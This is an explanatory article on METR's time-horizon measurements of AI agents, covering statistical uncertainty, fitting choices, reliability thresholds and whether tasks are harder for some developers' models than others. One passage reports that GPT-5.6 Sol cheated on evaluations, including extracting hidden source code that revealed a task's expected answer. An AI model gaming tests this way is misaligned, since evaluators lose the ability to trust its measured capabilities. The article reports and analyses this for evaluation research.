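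For the same reason, a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. When METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was still 14.5 hours, METR researcher Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to eight or 20 hours. *How to game the METR plot* goes further, arguing that with a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to stay on the exponential trend. This is a fair worry for an agent that fails only two or three tasks, but the claim is too strong for an agent in the middle of the range, where one more success in the example above adds 17%.

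Results on very short tasks also affect the highest horizon estimates. When METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that it succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now strictly better. This happened because the fitting method heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A failure adds 6.9 points to the penalty if the curve predicted success with 99.9% probability, and 3.5 points if it predicted 97%. A few failures on trivial tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Tasks well beyond the horizon would normally hold the long-task end of the curve in place, but TH1.1 has none above 30 hours. Of the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6's horizon fell substantially in this test.

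### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Running Opus 4.6 more often on the existing tasks would be much easier than writing new ones, but it would help little. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by AI and task, and found that 83% of the groups were unanimous, meaning all passes or all failures. About 60% would be unanimous if the runs were independent and had the success rates that METR's curve predicts.

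If ρ is the correlation between runs of one agent on one task, n runs carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred runs would be worth just under two. A hundred runs would establish very precisely how often Opus 4.6 solves those particular tasks. They would not reveal how it would do on other tasks of the same length, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

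### The correction of 3 March 2026

METR fits its curves by choosing the horizon and slope that make an agent's results most probable, which means maximizing a quantity called the log-likelihood. Until 3 March 2026, its program instead maximized

10 × log-likelihood − β²

The extra term, a form of regularization, penalized steep slopes and made the curves too shallow. Statisticians often use regularization to keep a model from fitting noise, but METR called its use here a modelling mistake because there was no good reason to push the slopes toward zero.

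A shallower curve lengthens the horizons of strong agents and shortens those of weak ones. If a strong agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks and the data fix the curve at that point, the curve reaches 50% at about 12.1 hours with a slope of 0.61 and at 14.5 hours with a slope of 0.57. Reducing the slope by 7% lengthens the horizon by almost a fifth because the 50% crossing is far from the tasks that fix the curve. For a weak agent, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so they fix the curve on the other side of the crossing, and a shallower slope moves the crossing toward shorter tasks.

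The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, including 17% for Opus 4.6 and 11% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Earlier models' horizons changed less, so the penalty had made growth look slightly too fast.

The change for Opus 4.6 is small compared with its interval, whose upper bound is 12 times the lower. But it shows why analysis choices matter more near the suite's ceiling, where fewer results are informative and a fixed penalty therefore has more influence. METR cited the mistake as an example of its results becoming more sensitive to such choices as models solved more of the suite's tasks.

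### METR's list of uncertainties

In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR listed what it considered the most important sources of uncertainty in the estimates. The table gives their effects on 50% horizons.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way, which the published intervals include |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
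| Tasks that are public | Usually small, but Opus 4.6's horizon is 40% shorter without them |
| Errors in human times | Perhaps 30% shorter for frontier models, with anything from zero to 60% possible |
| More complex models, such as a separate AI difficulty for each task | Unknown, but probably within the published intervals |

METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source. The suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours, and they differ in subject and messiness as well as length. If most tasks at one length happen to be optimization problems and most at another are debugging, an agent that is good at optimization will get a misleading curve.

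METR tried eleven alternatives for the shape of the curve. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on an easy task has less effect on the fit. Another averages the results of tasks within a factor of two in length. Across the reasonable methods, 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5, and those for other models generally varied less.

Thirty-four of the 228 tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls by nearly five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. On four of the RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5's success rates ranged from zero to 50%, and Opus 4.6's from 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR thinks the successes are probably real because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at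 optimization problems in general. Even so, a few eight-hour tasks account for most of the drop in the horizon.

The reductions in the table overlap, so multiplying them would be a mistake. Cutting the estimate by 35%, then 40%, then 30% would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of just over three hours. METR ran several combinations directly. When it used only the private tasks and corrected for errors in human times, four different curves gave horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, close to the lower end of the published interval. Most of the changes METR tried lowered the estimate, so based on these choices, 12 hours looks more like a high estimate than a low one.

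### Mythos Preview and the limit of 16 hours

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for a limited period in March 2026. It estimated the model's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart on 8 May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR attributed this to a shortage of long tasks and said it would not provide precise figures above 16 hours.

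Five tasks of 16 hours or more is a very small sample. Suppose all five take exactly 16 hours and an agent attempts each once. An agent with a 16-hour horizon passes 2.5 of them on average, and one with a 64-hour horizon passes 3.8. The weaker agent will pass four or more by luck 19% of the time, so a good result cannot reliably separate the two, even though their horizons differ by a factor of four. METR added that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. That is plausible, since such a model would also stop failing the many tasks between four and 16 hours.

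Despite the phrase "at least 16 hours", the data do not rule out a horizon well below 16 hours for Mythos Preview, because the interval starts at 8.5 hours. Its upper end, 55 hours, is lower than Opus 4.6's 66 hours even though Mythos Preview is the stronger model, which is a good reason not to read much into either upper end.

After May, some of the newest models had no published time horizon. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among these but does not give a reason for each. A missing estimate does not necessarily mean the model was too capable to measure. METR has limited capacity, each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and it publishes only estimates it can stand behind.

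METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. If the same runs count as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. Discarding those runs leaves several informative long tasks with no data, and the estimate becomes 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time human work.

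METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, it believed the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. Cheating would make any benchmark harder to interpret, but on a suite with plenty of long tasks, how cheating runs are counted would not change the result by a factor of 24.

### Overlapping intervals and the long trend

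In April 2026, critics of the chart argued that its intervals were so wide that METR could no longer distinguish models with obviously different abilities. They pointed out that the intervals for the first GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although Sonnet was clearly better. They also objected that the chart cut off the top of Opus 4.6's interval. A METR researcher agreed that the intervals were large, but said that most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite, which all the models share, so differences between models are generally significant.

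The reply is right that overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two models differ. If the suite happens to contain easy tasks, both models get horizons that are too long, and much of that error cancels when they are compared. If each horizon has a standard error of 0.63 doublings, as in the calculation with 31 tasks, and the errors are independent, two horizons must differ by a factor of 3.4 for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, a factor of 1.7 is enough. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by a factor of about three on TH1.1, so whether their difference is significant depends on how much of the error they share. The overlap between their intervals also has little to do with a ceiling, because both horizons lie in the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, where a small difference in ability changes the horizon a lot.

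The reply is somewhat weaker near the top of the suite, because the same change in the tasks affects strong agents far more than weak ones. In the earlier example of 31 eight-hour tasks, removing one that both a middling agent and a strong agent failed raises the middling agent's estimate, based on 15 passes, from 7.4 hours to eight. It raises the strong agent's estimate, based on 29 passes, from 207 hours to 480. Both errors are in the same direction, but subtracting the smaller from the larger still leaves most of the larger error.

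The long-term trend is therefore more reliable than the newest points. It covers years of models that failed many tasks, and errors shared across models largely cancel out of its slope. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, for example, errors in the human times changed individual horizons far more than they changed the doubling time. Lee concludes that nobody can say whether the apparent acceleration with Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

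### Lower bounds, adaptive testing and longer tasks

The easiest response to a ceiling is to report only a lower bound, as METR nearly did with Mythos Preview. A bound rests mainly on successes, which a saturated suite still records. It may be all that a reader needs, for example when a safety policy applies to any model that can do a day's work. A cautious bound for Mythos Preview would be the lower end of its interval, 8.5 hours, not 16. However, a bound does not show how much better one model is than another. Anyone who fits a trend also has to enter the result as "16 hours or more", because treating it as exactly 16 hours would make progress appear to slow down.

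Adaptive testing would use the existing tasks more efficiently. The GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, chooses each question based on the candidate's previous answers, so strong candidates don't spend time on easy questions. METR could similarly start an agent on one-hour tasks and move to longer ones as it succeeds. A full evaluation currently takes about a thousand runs, many on tasks that a frontier agent will almost certainly pass.

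However, agents would attempt different tasks in an adaptive test, so comparing them would require good difficulty estimates for every task. Tasks chosen close to the 50% point would also provide little information about the slope, or about how often an agent fails easy tasks. Most importantly, an adaptive test can only choose from existing tasks. For an agent with a horizon above 16 hours, it would use up the five longest tasks, and no harder ones would remain.

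Adding long tasks addresses the shortage directly. METR (2026) had already narrowed Opus 4.5's interval considerably in January by doubling the number of long tasks. With a slope of 0.57, estimating a horizon to within a factor of two takes about 47 tasks close to it in length, and estimating it to within a factor of 1.5 takes almost 140. A task provides at least 73% of its maximum information while the agent's horizon is within a factor of four of the task's length. Tasks four times as long as today's best horizon would therefore stay useful for the next four doublings, or 16 months if horizons double every four months.

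Measuring how long humans take is the expensive part. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of 47 such tasks would cost more than $1.1 million, even if everybody succeeded. Lee doubts that money would be enough, because many programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend weeks on a test.

Cotra also suspects that many month-long software projects are really collections of shorter tasks. Several people can often finish such a project sooner by building separate parts, whereas a person debugging one failing test cannot usefully hand out the steps, since each depends on what the last one revealed. If she is right, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make steady progress on projects of any size, and tasks much longer than that would not measure a new ability. She thinks this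 probably won't hold completely, because planning how to divide a six-month project could itself be a two-month task. METR nevertheless chose to add longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues published the first results from them in November 2026.

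## Time horizons at 80% and 99% success

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 very long software tasks at least some of the time, but Cotra counted only four that it solved reliably. Occasional successes like these count toward a 50% horizon, but someone who hands over work without checking it needs to know which tasks an agent completes nearly every time. METR therefore also reports an 80% horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the fitted curve predicts 80% success. It does not report a 99% horizon, though its FAQ includes a question about one.

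### How much reliability a job needs

How often an agent must succeed to be worth using depends mainly on whether someone can check its work quickly. Suppose a task takes a person an hour and checking the agent's answer takes ten minutes. If the person has to do the task themselves whenever the agent fails, the agent saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in six. If nobody can check the answer and each undetected mistake takes 50 hours to repair, the agent has to succeed more than 98% of the time to save time.

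Thomas Kwa, who led the 2025 paper on time horizons, gives a similar figure in METR's January note on the metric's limitations. He writes that some tasks are worth automating only if the success probability is at least 98%, because mistakes are serious and hard to detect. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the faster growth on TH1.1, one reader adds that reliability also matters when the attempt is expensive, as in moving a large ship. Software is fairly forgiving by these standards, since tests catch many mistakes and backups can undo others.

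Unsupervised work also tends to involve a series of tasks. If a project requires 20 tasks to all go right, an agent that succeeds at each one 80% of the time finishes the project about 1% of the time. At 99% per task, it finishes 82% of the time.

High reliability isn't always the right standard, though. Lewis gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate at all would be transformative. People fail at tasks too, so a fixed threshold may be stricter than the standard human workers meet. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore compares agents with METR's baseliners and defines the horizon as the longest task length at which the agent is more reliable than they are. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

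Much of that difference could come from the slopes of the two curves. The new horizon is the task length at which the agent's success curve crosses the human one. If the agent's log-odds of success fall by *a* per doubling of task length and the humans' fall by a smaller amount *b*, each doubling of the agent's 50% horizon moves the crossing by *a* / (*a* − *b*) doublings. With slopes of 0.565 and 0.4, that is 3.4 doublings, so if the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months, the crossing doubles every two months. The human curve is also a doubtful standard, since METR's baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with a task's length.

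### GPT-5's curve at higher thresholds

GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 137 minutes and its slope of 0.565 per doubling of task length can be used to calculate its horizon at any other success threshold. The logit of 99% is 4.595, and dividing it by the slope gives 8.13 doublings. Halving 137 minutes 8.13 times gives 29 seconds, so GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about that long or less.

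The half-minute figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The table shows four different curves that all pass through GPT-5's published horizons of 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

| Curve | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.3 minutes | 75 seconds |
| Logistic (METR's choice) | 9.2 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Weibull | 8.1 minutes | 14 seconds |
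| Cauchy | 3.1 minutes | less than a trillionth of a second |

The normal curve is an older standard in test theory. METR tried the other three in its March note on modelling assumptions. The Cauchy curve approaches 100% extremely slowly, which explains the absurd value in the last row. But the Weibull curve predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic curve, and its 99% horizon is only half as long.

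METR's suite also has too few very short tasks to show whether an agent's true success rate on them is 99%. It has 66 tasks that take people 30 seconds or less. An agent with a true rate of 99% would fail fewer than one of them on average, and an agent that passed all 66 could still have a true rate below 96%.

### Four runs in five, or four tasks in five

An 80% success rate can mean that an agent completes each task in four runs out of five, or that it always completes four tasks out of five and never the fifth. Both agents would have the same horizon, but they would be useful in different ways.

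If a program can recognize a correct answer, three independent attempts by the first agent will include at least one success 99.2% of the time. Extra attempts don't help the second agent, but it is the better choice when nobody can check the answers, provided that its users learn which kinds of task it fails. They can then assign those tasks to people and trust the agent with the rest.

METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If it passed half of its runs on the remaining third, its overall success rate was 50%. Allowing two attempts at every task would raise that to 58%, and five would raise it to 66%, but further attempts could not raise it past 67%. If GPT-5 had instead had a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, five attempts would have given 97%.

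Other agents are similarly consistent. In Nguyen and Fithian's data, 83% of the sets of runs had the same outcome on every run, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

Some of this consistency arises because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's second model gives each task its own difficulty, but it still needs a correlation between runs because an agent can be unusually good or bad at a particular task. The model draws a success probability for each pair of agent and task from a beta distribution, which puts most of the probabilities near zero or one when the correlation is high. With an average success rate of 50% and a correlation of 0.5, eight runs would all succeed or all fail 39% of the time, compared with less than 1% if the runs were independent.

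GPT-5's results near its horizon imply an even higher correlation between runs of the same task. On two thirds of these tasks, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. With about eight runs per task, a beta distribution of success rates reproduces that share at a correlation of roughly 0.74. At that correlation, eight runs of one task provide about as much information as 1.3 independent runs.

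Eight consecutive successes on a task are also weak evidence that an agent always succeeds at it, since at 95% confidence they rule out only success rates below 69%. Ruling out rates below 99% would take 299 consecutive successes on a single task, and METR currently makes six runs per task.

### Two horizons from one curve

METR's curve has two parameters, a horizon and a slope, and both depend on all of an agent's results. Kwa points out in the January note that the 80% horizon is therefore not a fully independent estimate, and that better results on long tasks can lower it.

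A hypothetical agent passes 90% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks, on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. METR's method gives it a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. A new version passes 40% of the 16-hour tasks and does as well as before on the others. Its 50% horizon rises to nearly five hours, but its 80% horizon falls to 24 minutes. The drop occurs because the extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole fitted curve, including the part that describes short tasks.

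When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell, but its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore keep an agent's 80% horizon low even if it is quite dependable on hour-long tasks.

Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer. He says METR had not adopted one because the 80% horizon began as a robustness check, METR wanted a method that readers could easily follow, and the suite had too few tasks to support more parameters. A slower method would also be a burden, because reproducing METR's analysis takes about 300,000 fits, mostly for the confidence intervals.

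In March, METR tried other curves and found that reasonable alternatives raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also removed its penalty on steep slopes that month. The penalty had made 80% horizons too short for every model, especially older ones.

### What a 99% horizon would require

Kwa estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. TH1.1 averages about 14 tasks per doubling of human time.

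The figure of 300 matches a rule of thumb in statistics. If an agent passes n different tasks without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 tasks. Even 300 tasks would give only a rough estimate. An agent that failed three of them would have an estimated success rate of 99%, with a 95% interval from 97.1% to 99.8%. On GPT-5's curve, the task lengths at the two ends of that interval differ 26-fold, so a precise horizon would need results from several bands.

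The tasks have to be diverse because rare failures may come from rare kinds of task. Three hundred small Python exercises could miss what causes the agent to fail in real use, such as an unusual file format or an ambiguous request. For current agents, the tasks would also have to be very short, and METR notes that short tasks are harder to design and harder to time reliably.

Kwa adds that measuring a 99% horizon requires far less than 1% of the tasks to be faulty. Suppose that 2% of the tasks at every length are broken, for example because the scoring program rejects correct answers. In a band of 300 tasks, six are then impossible to pass, so even a perfect agent can pass only 98%. No agent reaches 99% at any task length, so every agent has a 99% horizon of zero.

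The same faults do much less harm at lower thresholds, as GPT-5's curve shows.

| Success threshold | Horizon with sound tasks | Horizon with 2% broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 130 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 90% | 9.2 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| 95% | 3.7 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | zero |

METR usually fits a logistic curve, which always approaches 100% success as tasks get very short. The fit would therefore give a tiny 99% horizon even if the true horizon were zero.

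Faults that let agents pass unfairly matter far less than faults that make them fail unfairly. If 2% of the tasks had a loophole that let every agent pass, GPT-5's 99% horizon would grow by less than 3%. A suite for high thresholds therefore mainly needs protection against unfair failures. This standard is demanding, since METR removed or altered 68 of its 170 tasks in January 2026, and most of those 68 had faults of some kind.

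METR expects the true 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends have been very similar. The guess is reasonable, but the similarity is weak evidence for it, since both trends come from the same fitted curves. The failures that matter at 99%, such as an occasional misread instruction on an easy task, may become rarer at a different rate from failures on hard tasks.

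### The dispute over the 80% figures

In the February 2026 reanalysis that compared different growth curves, Moss also concluded that METR's 80% horizons overstate what agents can do by about a factor of ten. Moss's model, like Nguyen and Fithian's, sets each task's difficulty to the average for its length plus a random amount. That amount varied widely from task to task, and a sizable share of tasks were as hard for agents as average tasks 22 times as long.

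With so much spread in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. Moss's *typical* horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task picked at random, including the unusually hard ones.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 1 each time task length doubles. If every task is of average difficulty for its length, the agent's 80% horizon is 92 minutes. If instead half of the tasks at every length are as hard as average tasks 16 times as long, and the other half are as easy as average tasks one-sixteenth as long, then at 92 minutes the agent passes nearly all of the easy tasks but only about 7% of the hard ones. Its 50% horizon stays at four hours, but its 80% horizon falls to 11 minutes, where it passes 60% of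 the hard tasks.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's original figure of about 15 minutes. For the best models of early 2026, the marginal horizon was roughly six minutes. Moss thought this sounded short but was willing to believe it, since agents often need a few rounds of correction before they interpret a user's request correctly.

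Moss and METR's researchers agreed that the marginal definition is the useful one for predicting success on an unfamiliar task, but they disagreed about which horizon METR had been measuring. Moss's post had treated METR's numbers as roughly typical horizons. Kwa replied in the comments that METR never calculates an average difficulty, but fits its curve to all runs on all tasks of a given length, hard and easy alike, so the spread in difficulty has already made the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. Moss accepted that METR's horizons were not typical, but doubted that they were marginal either.

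Kwa also compared the horizons for what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal horizon was 5 minutes, while METR's horizon was 42 minutes.

Two other results suggest that a marginal horizon of five or six minutes is much too short. In the March note, METR plotted a smoothed average of Opus 4.6's success rates at each task length, without assuming anything about how difficulty varies. The average crosses 80% at a little over an hour. Opus 4.6 is stronger than Opus 4.5, but not by a factor of ten. Nguyen and Fithian's model also averages over the spread in difficulty, as the marginal definition requires, and for the strongest AIs it gives nearly the same success curve as a straight line in log human time.

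Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote the March note, had built a similar model. It used the marginal definition too, but its 80% horizons for the best recent models were about twice METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's spread was too wide because it covered both tasks with measured human times and tasks with only a researcher's estimate. A badly wrong estimate makes a task look unusually hard or easy for its length. Barry treated the two groups separately and used only the timed tasks to calculate horizons. He thought using only those tasks might also have raised his results somewhat, since many of his 50% horizons were longer than METR's too.

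Poor estimates can't fully explain Moss's result, since METR fits its own curve to the same times. Moss's model also uses a single spread for all task lengths, and in its fit a cluster of very short tasks came out far easier than expected for their length. Those outliers may have widened the spread for tasks of several minutes too. Nguyen and Fithian avoided this by letting the spread change with length.

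METR's March note adjusts the horizons in the other direction. It finds that errors in the human times make 80% horizons too short, and that they should perhaps rise by about 20%, though anything from no change to 50% is possible. Suppose a group of tasks is recorded as taking 25 minutes, which is GPT-5's 80% horizon. If half of them really take four times as long and the other half a quarter as long, GPT-5 should pass about 56% of the long ones and 93% of the short ones. The average is 74%, because the long tasks lower the success rate more than the short ones raise it. The measured curve therefore drops below 80% at a shorter length than it should.

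The two effects are compatible. According to Kwa, removing the errors in human times would lengthen METR's 80% horizons to marginal horizons, and also removing the differences in difficulty would lengthen them further, to typical horizons. A user who wants to know an agent's chances on a random task should make only the first correction, because the differences in difficulty are real.

The two estimates of METR's error are incompatible, since METR's 80% horizons cannot be both ten times too long and about 20% too short as measures of the same thing. The smoothed averages and Nguyen and Fithian's model both favour METR's side. Moss acknowledged that the marginal figures hold only if the recorded human times are true, and that estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on a model's starting assumptions.

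### Growth at 50% and 80% since 2025

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled about every seven months. In early 2026, the 50% horizon seemed to start growing faster than the 80% horizon. METR's first figures for Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. For Opus 4.5, they were 5 hours 20 minutes and, if Kwa identified the model correctly, 42 minutes. By these figures, the 50% horizon grew by 1.4 doublings between the two models and the 80% horizon by only 0.6.

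Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed the same thing. One saw little growth in the 80% horizons after GPT-4, then rapid growth up to OpenAI's o3, then a return to the earlier, slower pace. The reader attributed the slowdown to the difficulty of expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) once it took up a large share of developers' computing power. Another passed on a friend's suggestion that noise had inflated the recent 50% horizons, and a third replied that some METR staff thought so too.

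The second explanation fits the March results better. After METR corrected its fitting mistake, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon, compared with 5.5 times for GPT-5 on TH1.0. But the large ratio for Opus 4.6 depends on giving each agent its own slope. With a single slope for all agents, METR's March figures imply a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes, a ratio of 5.2.

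If all agents share the same slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every agent, so the two horizons have to grow at the same rate. A fit that assumes a shared slope therefore cannot prove that they did. But it predicts results on unseen tasks better than a fit with separate slopes, which suggests that much of the apparent separation between the horizons is noise in the slope estimates. The best reading of the early 2026 data is that 80% horizons kept growing, and that nobody has shown they grew more slowly than 50% horizons.

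For frontier models, the 80% horizon has the practical advantage of being further from the top of the suite. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is a little over an hour, and TH1.1 still has many tasks shorter and longer than that, while the model's 50% horizon is close to the top. When METR corrected for noise in the human times and fitted five different curves, the estimates of the 80% horizon ranged from 74 to 90 minutes. With only the private tasks, they ranged from 61 to 71 minutes. These differences are small compared with the published interval for the 50% horizon, but they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

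## Tasks whose difficulty depends on the agent or the date

Without METR's public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops from 12 hours to about seven. The model may be good at optimization problems, as METR suspects, or these tasks may have become easier for this model in particular, for instance because its training data included solutions. METR's formula can't represent either explanation because it assumes that each task is equally difficult for all agents on all dates, an assumption that examination boards check for each of their questions.

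### Comparing agents of equal ability

Testers call a raw difference between two groups' results on a question *impact*. It counts as differential item functioning (DIF) only if it remains between test takers of equal ability. Briggs illustrates this in *Differential Item Functioning* with a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. The male students did 7.6 percentage points better on question 8, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once Briggs compared students with similar total scores. On question 20, 28% of the male and 16% of the female students answered correctly. Among students with similar total scores, the male students' odds of answering it correctly were still almost 1.9 times the female students' odds.

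Briggs used the Mantel-Haenszel method, which sorts test takers into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band. In a hypothetical example, five AI agents from developer A and five from developer B have about the same overall ability, and each attempts the same task eight times.

| | Passed | Failed | Odds of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A's agents | 30 | 10 | 3.00 |
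| Developer B's agents | 18 | 22 | 0.82 |

The odds ratio is 3.00 / 0.82, or about 3.7. If the task were equally hard for both groups, the ratio would be close to 1. With several ability bands, the method combines them into one ratio:

α = Σ (A·D / T) / Σ (B·C / T)

In each band, A and B are the first group's passes and failures, C and D are the second group's, and T is the total number of runs. If weaker agents from the two developers passed 12 of 40 and 4 of 40 runs on the same task, that band's ratio would be 3.9 and the combined ratio would still be about 3.7.

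Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs many American admissions tests, multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35 and treats a result beyond 1.5 in either direction as large. That corresponds to an odds ratio above 1.9 or below 0.53, so the invented task would be far beyond that threshold. ETS would keep such a question only if subject experts could justify it. With GPT-5's slope of 0.565 per doubling, the invented task's odds ratio means it is as hard for developer B's agents as a task almost five times as long.

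Logistic regression does the same job without bands:

logit p = c₀ + c₁ θ + c₂ g + c₃ θ g

Here θ is the agent's ability and g is 1 for developer A and 0 for developer B. If c₂ is nonzero and c₃ is zero, the task favours one group by the same amount at every level of ability. In the example, c₂ would be ln 3.7, or about 1.3. If c₃ is nonzero, the size of the advantage depends on ability, and the task can even favour A's weak agents and B's strong ones. The Mantel-Haenszel method often misses that pattern.

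### A few dozen agents are too few

Repeated runs of one agent are not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 95% interval for the odds ratio in the example is 0.5 to 27, and the difference is not significant. Treating the 80 runs as independent would narrow the interval to 1.4 to 9.5 and make the difference appear significant. Under the same assumptions, including the correlation of 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 25 agents from each developer if the tester had picked the task in advance. Finding it in a search through all 228 tasks of TH1.1, with a correction for the number of tests, would require about 64 from each, whereas Nguyen and Fithian had 26 AIs in total.

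School and health researchers work with much larger groups. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* recommends at least 200 respondents per group for logistic regression. Even large samples don't guarantee detection. In *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, Zwick (2012) found that the ETS rule for large differences often missed questions it should have flagged.

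Statistical tests can also produce false alarms. Testing 228 sound tasks at the 5% significance level would flag about 11 by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when only about 5% of an assessment's questions are flagged, many of those flags may be false.

The closest thing to a real test for differential item functioning (DIF) between developers comes from a safety benchmark. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 398 HarmBench prompts that try to get a model to do something harmful. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three ability bands. To avoid false positives, they simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and flagged a prompt only if its statistic exceeded the 95th percentile of the largest values in those simulations. They flagged 13 prompts.

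The researchers then matched the models on separate scores for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. Only one of the 13 flags remained. Most had probably appeared because the overall score mixes several abilities, so two models can reach the same total in different ways. Stewart and colleagues don't conclude that the developers are alike, because matching models on a score based only on copyright prompts can hide a real difference in how the developers treat copyright. Models from one developer also share training methods, so 11 of them provide less evidence than 11 unrelated models would.

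The same study shows why matching matters. Models available only through a company's service passed 78% of the prompts on average, and models with downloadable weights passed 51%. After matching, no prompt favoured either group, so the whole 27-point gap was impact.

Some evidence suggests that few questions are hard for only one model family. *RankLLM* (2026) examined 30 models and 35,550 questions and found 246 questions (0.69%) whose difficulty came almost entirely from the failures of one family, such as Qwen or Llama. None were among the thousand hardest. This result doesn't rule out smaller differences between families, such as an odds ratio of two or three, which would not meet the paper's criterion but would still matter on a suite with few long tasks.

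### Cybersecurity contests in TH1.0

TH1.0 had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that contained the best agents' horizons for most of 2025. Only six took between two and four hours, and most of those came from cybersecurity contests, where the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours and none on tasks of two to four hours. Its horizon was just under an hour.

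A sudden drop from 60% to zero is hard to explain by task length alone. One guess is that Anthropic had been cautious about training its models in hacking, but nobody outside the company can check this. With only six tasks, chance may also have played a part.

Suppose a suite has seven tasks per doubling of human time, as TH1.0 did between one and four hours, and all agents' curves have the same slope. Moving an agent's curve to the right by one doubling then adds seven successes to the predicted total. The fit makes the predicted total equal the actual one, so each additional task that the agent solves lengthens its horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. If a developer's training enabled a model to solve four more contest tasks, its horizon would lengthen by 49%, from just under an hour to almost an hour and a half, even if the model got no better at anything else. METR's weighting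 by task family would reduce the effect if the four tasks belonged to one family.

With TH1.1's average of about 14 tasks per doubling, the gain from four contest tasks would fall to 22%. More tasks in each length band, from more subjects, therefore protect against uneven difficulty even when nobody can identify the uneven tasks.

### What makes a task easier than its length suggests

Researchers have suggested that agents might do well on a task when they can check their own work with little effort, when known methods are enough, or when the task resembles their training. In 2026, a researcher used METR's data to test about 25 task properties like these.

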